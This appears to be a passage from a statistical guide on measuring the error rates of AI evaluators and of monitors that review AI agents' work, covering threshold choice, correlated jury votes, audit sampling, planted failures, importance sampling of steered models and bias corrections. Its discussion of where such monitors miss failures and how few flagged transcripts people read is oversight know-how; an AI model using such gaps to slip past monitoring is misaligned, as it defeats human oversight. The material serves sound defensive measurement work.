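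Bista and colleagues show that the false alarm rate can exceed its conformal limit by at most ε if the mix of sound items shifts by a total variation distance of ε, meaning that no type of item becomes more or less common by more than ε. This bound helps little when the limit is tight, since a shift of 5 percentage points could turn 1% into 6%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) recommends measuring the shift and recalibrating before it is large enough to push the old threshold over its limit. In its tests on agents' tool calls, a fixed threshold exceeded a 2% limit once the distance passed about 0.41.

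### Evaluators that answer only yes or no

An evaluator that returns only a verdict has a threshold that nobody can see or adjust directly, but a developer who can read the probabilities behind the verdict can adjust it. In the study by Barrios and Barrios, Qwen3.5-2B gave the photographer on the track a 27% chance of being unsafe and one safely above a rail yard 8.5%. It ranked the two scenes correctly but called both safe because neither passed 50%. On the benchmark containing this pair, the best single threshold would have raised the model's accuracy from 70% to 79%.

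Asking for a confidence rating is less dependable. In the restaurant experiment, one model's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so no threshold on that rating could remove many of its false alarms. Another model's confidence was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected a recommendation, which is enough to be useful.

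The remaining option is to tell the evaluator to be stricter. This might lower its threshold for flagging, or it might just lead the evaluator to flag more items at random. Measuring both error rates shows which happened. Suppose the evaluator from the first section, with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, gets a stricter prompt and its recall rises to 68%. If only the threshold moved, its false alarm rate should be about 8%. If it now flags a random fifth of what it used to accept, its false alarm rate will be 24%, and d′ will have fallen from 1.9 to 1.2.

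There is little evidence on which of these happens. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, a longer, more detailed prompt made graders stricter but no more accurate. Cai and colleagues found that warning models to be cautious gave limited protection against plausible explanations, and that the benefit varied by model. Wording can clearly move a threshold, sometimes by accident. Across three rewordings of one prompt, the accuracy that Qwen3.5-2B lost to a badly placed threshold ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points. But a prompt gives only crude control over the threshold, and a team needs labelled items to measure how far it has moved.

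Yes-or-no answers also make an evaluator look more consistent than it is. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a shift from a confident "yes" to a hesitant one doesn't change the verdict, whereas a similar shift on a five-point scale changes the score.

### Counting votes

Counting the votes to flag turns several yes-or-no verdicts into a score. The threshold is then the number of votes required, which need not be a majority. The minority veto that worked for feedback on student programs required four votes out of 14.

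If five copies of the first section's evaluator made their mistakes independently, voting would greatly improve on its 40% miss rate and 5% false alarm rate. The last two columns show what happens if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 within each class of item:

| Votes needed to flag | Miss rate, independent | False alarm rate, independent | Miss rate, correlated | False alarm rate, correlated |
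|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1% | 22.6% | 26% | 8.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 9% | 2.3% | 33% | 6.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 0.1% | 40% | 4.7% |

When evaluators' errors are correlated, a majority vote of five is hardly better than a single evaluator. Changing the number of votes still moves the threshold, but over a much narrower range.

The correlated columns use the beta-binomial formula, which *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) applied to juries of AI judges. Each jury was one model run several times, and each run chose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the correlation between errors was 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

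Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. The beta-binomial formula's predictions were typically off by less than 1 point, partly because the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes they used to test the formula.

Mixing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues tested mixed juries, which also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In Yue and Vance's study, when one of four graders from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five graders still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former capitals that the model gave in training.

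### A suspicious filter and a careful second look

A team can also run two evaluators in sequence. The first flags anything slightly suspicious, and the second examines only those items and makes the final decision. Claude Code's permission checker works this way. Let r₁ and f₁ be the first stage's recall and false alarm rate, and r₂ and f₂ the second stage's rates on the items it receives. An item gets a final flag only if both stages flag it, so

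combined miss rate = 1 − r₁ × r₂

combined false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

Suppose the first stage catches 97% of flaws and flags 20% of sound items, and the second catches 90% and flags 2%. Together they miss 12.7% of flaws and flag 0.4% of sound items. Out of 100,000 items with 100 flaws, about 20,000 reach the second stage, which flags about 490, including 87 with flaws. Precision is 18%, compared with 4% if the second stage checked every item on its own, but the two stages together miss about three more flaws.

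The calculation assumes that f₂ stays at 2% on the sound items that the first stage flagged. Those items may be hard for the second stage too, especially if both stages use the same model. If the second stage repeated the first stage's verdict on a tenth of the items it received, the final false alarms would rise from about 400 to 2,400 and precision would fall to under 4%. *Agentic Security* (2026) therefore recommends a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, such as a model from another company, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something the first model can't fake.

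The first stage needs a very low threshold because the second stage can't recover what the first discards. The cost rule also implies a very low threshold, since a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second look. If a second look costs one cent, a miss costs $1,000 and the second stage catches 90% of flaws, it is worth forwarding any item with more than about a 1 in 90,000 chance of being flawed. This calculation ignores the few false alarms that get past both stages.

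How much work this saves depends on how well the first stage separates flawed items from sound ones. With a d′ of 2.6, it would have to forward 24% of sound items to catch 97% of flaws, and 39% to catch 99%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a case in which a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and needs very little compute, screened conversations for a language model. Together they kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the classifier alone.

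A weak first-stage filter can make a two-stage design pointless. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a lightweight filter in a system that finds pop-ups covering web pages. To keep 95% of the pop-ups, the filter had to forward 89% of the 2,364 pages to the stronger model. When it forwarded 47%, it missed 31% of the pop-ups, and the second stage could not recover them. The paper recommends running the stronger model on every page and using the filter only when traffic is too heavy for that.

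## How can a miss rate be measured when failures are rare?

To measure a miss rate, someone has to look for flaws among the items the evaluator accepted. When failures are rare, ruling out a high miss rate can take tens of thousands of random checks. Teams can use fewer checks if they sample suspicious items more heavily, plant failures, or extrapolate from near misses, but each of these methods depends on an assumption that is hard to test.

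Measuring a miss rate requires examples with known flaws. The median misbehaviour in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT appeared in about one reply in 4,000. At that rate, collecting 100 examples by random sampling would mean labelling about 400,000 replies.

### Reviewers mostly see flagged items

Few teams check accepted items in such numbers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work per week, and that people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so tens of millions a week go unflagged. If reviewers look only at flagged transcripts, every failure they find is one the monitor caught, and recall calculated from their findings would be 100% however many failures it missed.

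Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which doctors screen 500 people for cancer with a scan, and a biopsy settles whether someone has the disease:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
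|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If people with the same scan result had cancer at the same rate whether or not they had a biopsy, the scan caught 67 cancers and missed 50, a recall of 57%. Counting only people who had a biopsy also makes false alarms look more common. The scan wrongly flagged 42% of the healthy people in that group, but an estimated 9% of all healthy people.

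The correction becomes unstable when reviewers find few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected recall would have been 77%, compared with 87% if they had found one and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, and calculate that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

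Verification bias is also common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. Figures for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer suggest that the distortion can be large. *Beyond PSA* (Al Barajraji, Coscarella and colleagues, 2025) reports a recall of 93% among men whom doctors had referred for investigation. In a trial that recommended a biopsy to every participant at the end, recall at nearly the same cut-off was 20.5%. The trial enrolled healthy men with low PSA levels, so verification bias explains only part of the gap.

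### What finding nothing proves

The remedy is to check a random sample of accepted items. If reviewers find no flawed items in a sample of n, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the flawed share of accepted items at about 3/n. This is because, if a share x is flawed, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when x is about 3/n.

Suppose a monitor flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 actions, and reviewers confirm that 500 of those are flawed. They also check 3,000 of the 995,000 accepted actions and find nothing wrong. The upper bound on the rate of flaws among accepted actions is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so up to about 995 flaws may remain. Recall could be as low as 500 out of 1,495, or about a third.

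Showing that recall is high takes many more checks:

| Recall to demonstrate | Flaws the monitor can have missed | Accepted actions to check, finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 995 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 6,000 |
| 80% | 125 | 24,000 |
| 90% | 56 | 54,000 |
| 95% | 26 | 113,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because a good monitor still misses some flaws. If recall were really 95%, reviewers who checked 54,000 accepted actions would find at least one missed flaw in about three audits out of four, and those audits would fail to show a recall of 90%. A team can spread the checks over several months, but only if it leaves the monitor unchanged and the mix of failures stays roughly the same.

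Each of the 3,000 checked actions represents about 332 accepted ones, so labeling a single checked action as flawed, even by mistake, would lower the estimated recall from 100% to 60%.

Reviewers can also overlook flaws. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. If reviewers notice every flaw in flagged actions but only half the flaws in accepted ones, up to 1,990 flaws may remain among the accepted actions, and recall could be as low as 20%. Mixing flagged and accepted actions in one queue, without telling reviewers which is which, would at least make them equally careful with both.

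### Sampling suspicious items more heavily

Most items checked in a random audit look entirely harmless. If the evaluator gives scores, reviewers can focus on items just below the threshold, where missed flaws are likely to be more common.

Suppose the monitor in the example missed 300 flaws, so its recall is 62.5%, and 270 of them are among the 15,000 accepted actions with the highest suspicion scores. A random sample of 3,000 accepted actions would contain no flaws about 40% of the time. If reviewers instead check 1,500 of those 15,000 actions and 1,500 of the other 980,000, they will find about 27 flaws in the suspicious group. Each checked action in that group represents ten, so they will estimate about 270 missed flaws. They will usually find none in the other group, so they will estimate recall at about 65%, close to the true 62.5%.

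Sampling suspicious items more heavily improves the estimate but weakens the guarantee. If a check of 1,500 low-scoring actions finds no flaws, there could still be up to 1,960 among the 980,000, so recall could be as low as 18%. The heavier sampling mainly finds flaws that the monitor nearly caught. Ruling out many flaws with low scores still requires checking many low-scoring items.

Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

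Each item first gets a weight based on its number of views and a risk score from the company's existing safety models:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

Here ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the weight, and ε is a small positive number. Pinterest sets both ν and γ to 1. New items without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median score.

The system then draws the day's sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items. On each draw, an item's probability p of being selected is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A language model labels each sampled item 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Experts check the model's labels before Pinterest launches a new measurement, and people keep checking a random part of the sample afterwards.

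The last step reverses the effect of the uneven sampling:

estimated share = Σ(views × label / p) / Σ(views / p)

This is a Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. If two items have the same number of views but one is nine times as likely to be drawn, that one's label counts for a ninth as much. The risk score therefore affects which items are sent to the language model, but not how much risky content the system reports on average.

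The same weights can give a miss rate if the team also records whether its evaluator accepted each sampled item:

estimated miss rate = Σ(1 / p, over flawed items the evaluator accepted) / Σ(1 / p, over all flawed items)

**Effective sample size.** Uneven weights reduce precision because a few items can dominate the estimate. If each sampled item has weight a = views / p, the effective sample size is (Σa)² / Σa². This equals the number of labels when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when one item's weight far exceeds the rest combined.

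Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% broke the policy, and drew 10,000 for labelling. They repeated this 500 times for each setting of γ:

| γ | Effective sample size, as a share of labels | Width of 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 100% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 43% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1% | 2.9 |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and nearly halved the width of the interval. Getting an interval that narrow at γ = 0 would take more than three times as many labels. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the estimate was worse than with no risk score, because a violation with a low score rarely entered the sample and had a very large weight in the estimate when it did.

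The researchers also made the risk score less accurate, as might happen if a safety model became outdated. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals widened by 27% with a moderate loss of accuracy and by 63% with a severe one. The effective sample size hardly changed, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in each sample. In production, samples drawn using the risk score have contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

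**Every item needs a chance of selection.** On each draw, an item adds views × label / p to the top sum with probability p, so its average contribution is views × label, however small p is. But if p is zero, the item is never drawn, and no reweighting can make up for that. A team that samples only from items above some risk score would measure flaws among those items alone, which is verification bias again.

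A tiny chance of being sampled isn't much better in practice than none. In the simulation, ε was one-millionth, so a violation with average views and a risk score of zero would appear in a daily sample of 10,000 about once in 17,000 years. The simulation contained hardly any such violations, because violating items scored 0.8 on average and the rest 0.2, with little overlap. A real evaluator could give near-zero scores to many more violations. One safeguard is to draw a fifth of the sample at random, so that no item counts for more than five times what it would in a plain random sample. Another is to take the risk score from a different model than the evaluator under test.

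Labelling errors can also distort the measurement. If 0.1% of items are flawed and the labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of sound items as flawed, the measured share of flawed items will be nearly double the true share unless the team corrects for these errors.

### Planting failures

Instead of searching for flaws, a team can plant them and count how many the evaluator accepts. This requires no extra labeling, because whoever planted a flaw knows it is there. If the evaluator catches 95 of 100 planted flaws, its miss rate on flaws of that kind is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. A random audit could need over 50,000 checks to produce a similar estimate.

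Real failures may differ from the planted ones. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of planted failures and of real failures that resemble them, but 80% of other real failures. If 60% of real failures resemble the planted ones, its real miss rate is 35%. Planting more failures of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate.

Failures created for a test are often too obvious, which can make the miss rate look lower than it is. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how researchers developed an AI scanner that reads agents' logs for signs that a benchmark let the agent see the answers. Human graders found very few such cases in most of the benchmarks, so the researchers added synthetic ones. In some of these, they had told the agent to reveal that it had access to the answers, for instance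 by announcing it. The scanner almost always flagged those cases, but they were much less realistic. A team that deliberately plants subtle failures could instead overstate the miss rate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both plant failures to test the monitors that review their internal agents' work, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. GovAI argues that the results mean little unless the planted attacks resemble real ones. It also points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. People read about 50 of every 100,000 flagged transcripts, so a monitor could flag 95% of attacks and reviewers could still see almost none of them if the filters in between screened them out.

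Real failures that someone noticed independently are another source of test cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The 52 real cases behind Claude Code's miss rate have a similar weakness, because someone had noticed each one. The share of employee reports that the monitor flagged probably overestimates its recall, because conspicuous failures are probably easier for both people and monitors to catch. It would be a fair estimate if employees and the monitor detected failures independently of each other.

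### Making the model fail more often

Researchers can also get failures from the model itself by making it more likely to misbehave and then correcting their estimates for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called importance sampling, to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request.

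Testing one answer per request gives little information about rare failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

To avoid sampling so many, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make it more willing to comply. They drew answers from this unsafe version and weighted each one by

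probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

An answer that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original therefore counts as one hundredth of an answer. The weighted share of harmful answers estimates how often the original model would produce them. The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could, for the same reason that every item at Pinterest must have a chance of selection. The researchers ensured this by mixing in some of the original model's behaviour.

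About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so estimates far below one in 10,000 are largely unchecked. Small changes in wording could also change the estimates greatly. For one request about making people feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 after a paraphrase. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users will see a failure.

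Importance sampling measures how often the model fails, but it relies on an AI judge to recognise the failures, so it can't reveal any that the judge misses. If people labelled the sampled answers, a team could run its monitor on them and use the same importance weights to estimate the monitor's miss rate on those requests. Importance sampling requires access to the model's parameters, which outside auditors often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative that doesn't require this access.

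### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical test. Even OpenAI's simulated deployments could reliably detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from near misses. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model misbehaves, which they call the elicitation probability. They then use the results from a few hundred prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands.

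They first convert each probability P to a score, ψ = −log(−log P), which rises as P rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, the method assumes that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b) / a. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

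Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability, P, of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. −log P is a third lower for the prompts that are ten times rarer. If each further tenfold step lowers it by another third, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a probability of at least about 1.7%. The team would have forecast a noticeable risk without observing any failures.

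Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for a simulated deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

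Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku checked sampled answers for a keyword, which comes closer to measuring actual harm. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5, although they started from larger probabilities.

The method assumes that the scores continue along a straight line far beyond the test set, and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. If one user in 10,000 tries a new way of bypassing the model's safeguards, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no example of it, so its scores will not reflect the danger. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines both assumptions in detail.

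Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the line was fitted to 250 prompts and the test covered only 2,050 more.

Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. Using their estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests, they predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. That was an easier test, because the second group was only about twice as large and the random split would usually put paraphrases of the same request in both groups.

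Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 test sets. It requires a set of prompts as large as the deployment being forecast, so it helps most when a team needs repeated forecasts for similar tasks.

Like importance sampling, these forecasts estimate how often the model fails, not how often the evaluator catches the failures. In principle, a team could estimate recall by dividing the number of failures its monitor caught by the number forecast. But if the monitor caught 500 failures and the forecast of 1,000 could be off by up to a factor of ten either way, recall could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

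### Choosing a method

| Method | Labels or samples needed | Main assumption | Rarest failure within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of accepted items | n human labels | Reviewers recognise flaws | About 3 in n |
| Weighted sampling | 10,000–100,000 AI labels a day at Pinterest | Most flaws have high risk scores, and every item can be selected | Roughly 6–11 times rarer than without risk scores, at Pinterest |
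| Planted failures | About 100 per kind of failure | Planted failures resemble real ones | Any failure that someone can imagine and imitate |
| Importance sampling | About 500 outputs per request | The judge is reliable, and the unsafe version can produce every failure | About 1 in 10,000 outputs |
| Extreme-value forecasting | 100–1,000 prompts, each with a measured failure probability | The line continues, and the test includes the worst kinds of prompt | About 1 in 90,000 prompts, in tests |

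Testing a monitor on planted failures is the easiest first step, since a monitor that misses obvious attacks needs fixing before anyone audits it. If it passes, the team still needs to check what it accepts in real use, because only those checks can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. Weighted sampling gets the most information from a limited number of checks, as long as the team reserves some for items chosen at random.

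## Can a failure count be corrected for the evaluator's known errors?

Yes, but when failures are rare, the correction is useful only if a team knows the evaluator's false alarm rate very precisely. An evaluator's count includes sound items it wrongly flagged and leaves out flawed items it missed. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true number of failures. But teams have to estimate those rates from labelled examples, and the uncertainty in the false alarm rate can easily be larger than the failure rate they want to measure.

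### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. As before, p is the base rate, r the evaluator's recall and f its false alarm rate. Adding the correct flags to the false alarms gives

flagged rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (r − f)

Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

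Subtracting f removes the flags the evaluator would raise even if every item were sound, and dividing by r − f makes up for the flaws it missed. The evaluator from the first section flagged 16% of 1,000 items, with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The formula gives (16 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 20%, which is the true share of flawed items.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the formula can fail. If r equals f, the evaluator flags flawed and sound items equally often, so the number of flags contains no information about the number of flaws. If the assumed error rates couldn't have produced the observed flagged rate, the estimated failure rate falls below 0% or above 100%.

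### A lenient monitor can overcount failures

As the second section showed, a lenient evaluator can flag more items than are flawed if flaws are rare enough. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1% checks 100,000 items, of which 500 (0.5%) are flawed. It correctly flags 300 flawed items and wrongly flags 995 sound ones. It therefore flags 1.3% of all items, more than two and a half times the true rate, because sound items outnumber flawed ones by 199 to 1.

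Lee and colleagues give a formula for this bias. With m for the miss rate, it is

flagged rate − true rate = (m + f) × (f / (m + f) − p)

The evaluator overcounts flaws when the base rate is below f / (m + f) and undercounts them when it is above. For the monitor in the example, the two errors cancel at a base rate of 2.4%.

In the paper's example, a judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when above. A model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%, so the judge would shrink the gap between them from 45 percentage points to 27.

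Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Each simulation had 1,000 answers to grade and 200 human-labelled answers for estimating the judge's error rates. Confidence intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the errors cancel. Intervals based on the corrected scores contained it about 95% of the time.

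### How the correction breaks down

With the exact error rates, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.5% from the monitor's 1.3%. Suppose instead that the team estimated the false alarm rate by running the monitor on 300 sound items, and it flagged three. The estimate of 1% happens to be right, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. Putting those limits into the formula gives estimates of the true rate ranging from −2.8% to 1.8%.

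Narrowing that range takes a very large number of labelled sound items:

| Sound items labelled | False alarms among them | Corrected rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | −2.8% to 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | −0.9% to 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 30 | −0.2% to 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% to 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.4% to 0.6% |

It takes nearly 6,000 just to show that the true rate is above zero. These intervals treat the recall and the flagged rate as exact, but uncertainty about recall affects the corrected rate much less. If the team measured recall on only 100 flawed items and the monitor caught 60, the corrected rate would range from 0.43% to 0.61%.

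Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, researchers in Santa Clara, California, tested 3,330 people for antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) were positive. The test had given two false positives among 401 samples known to be negative, a rate of 0.5%. Correcting for the test's known errors gives a true rate of about 1.1%. But Toulis (2020) points out in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* that two in 401 is also compatible with a false positive rate of 1.5%, which would produce about 50 positives even if nobody had been infected. Toulis checked every combination of error rates and prevalence against the data and could conclude only that between 0% and 2% of the sample had antibodies. The same method gave a usable range of 13% to 17% for New York state, where infection was far more common.

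The corrected estimate in Edwards and colleagues' own example is even less certain. In a health survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

AI researchers have run into the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to measure how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled items, and correcting for the judge's errors put three of the four models' rates below zero. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

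When a corrected rate comes out negative, some researchers replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so if it matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the corrected rate was set to zero. But with only 94 pairs, the false match rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 9%. The paper's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, which would not be visible if zero were reported alone.

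### Which labels to collect

Lee and colleagues' confidence interval shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the evaluator flags a share a of n items, and a team has measured its error rates on a calibration set with S sound and F flawed items. The squared standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

[a(1 − a) / n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) / S + p² × r(1 − r) / F] / (r − f)²

The three terms in the square brackets represent uncertainty about the flagged rate, the false alarm rate and recall. When flaws are rare, p² is tiny, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. The calculation also adjusts for small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each measured error rate, and it limits the interval to between 0% and 100%. For the monitor tested on 300 sound and 100 flawed items, the interval would run from 0% to about 2.1%.

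The researchers also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

F / S ≈ (share flagged / share accepted) × √(m / f)

For the example monitor, the rule gives about 12 sound items for each flawed one. With 1,000 labels, this makes the interval 26% narrower than an even split would. The rule assumes that both error rates are close to zero, but this monitor misses 40% of flaws. Minimising the full formula gives a ratio of about 40 to 1, but the interval would be only 2% narrower still.

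*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) proposes combining evidence about a test's error rates from several experiments while allowing the rates to vary between experiments. This could help a team that has tested its monitor on many sets of sound items, though if the monitor's error rate varied widely between sets, the estimate for a new set would remain uncertain.

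### Prediction-powered inference

If people can label a random sample of the stream itself, there is no need to estimate the evaluator's error rates separately. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the evaluator's flagged rate and adds the average difference between the human labels and the evaluator's verdicts in the sample:

estimate = flagged rate in the stream + (human flaw rate − flagged rate) in the sample

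A refinement called PPI++ instead starts with the human flaw rate and uses the evaluator to adjust it:

estimate = human flaw rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the stream − flagged rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain more flagged items than usual, it probably contains more flaws too, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. The weight λ minimises the variance of the estimate. If the evaluator is useless, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

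In Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a proof shows that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the evaluator is imperfect but better than chance, and that PPI++ does at least as well as any standard method. Their simulations covered base rates from 10% to 90%. This table applies their formulas to the monitor in the example, with a base rate of 0.5%, 10,000 human labels and a much larger number of verdicts. The last row is calculated separately:

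| Method | Margin of error (95%) | Labels needed for a margin of ±0.14 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.14 points | 10,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.35 points | 64,000 |
| PPI | ±0.21 points | 24,000 |
| PPI++ | ±0.13 points | 8,600 |
| Separate random samples of flagged and accepted items | ±0.10 points | 5,000 |

Both Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI are worse than ignoring the monitor and counting the flaws that people find, because the monitor's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. At 60% recall, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.06% for Rogan–Gladen to beat the human labels alone.

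Even for common outcomes, adding an AI evaluator to human labels doesn't always improve the estimate. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

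The most efficient method in the table labels about 1,100 flagged items and 8,900 accepted ones, then weights each group by its share of the stream. This is the weighted sampling described in the previous section, with the evaluator's verdict as the risk score.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

Another approach estimates the base rate, recall and false alarm rate together, choosing the values that best fit both the human labels and the evaluator's verdicts. Without further restrictions, this has the same large-sample variance as PPI++. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict recall and the false alarm rate each to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. These intervals narrow as the number of labels grows.

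The limits reduce variance but introduce some bias. On a set of toxic comments and a set of potentially unsafe chatbot answers, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is a cut of about 5% in the typical error. A version that grouped the items by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately cut the squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

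Shen and colleagues also calculate the effect of setting the error rates in advance. For the example monitor with 10,000 labels and a million verdicts, knowing both rates exactly would shrink the margin of error from ±0.13 points to ±0.04. But setting the false alarm rate just 0.1 points too high would lower the estimate by about 0.16 points. At a base rate of 0.5%, an error in the false alarm rate shifts the estimate 199 times as much as an equal error in recall, so a 0.1-point error in recall would hardly matter.

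### When the labelled items come from somewhere else

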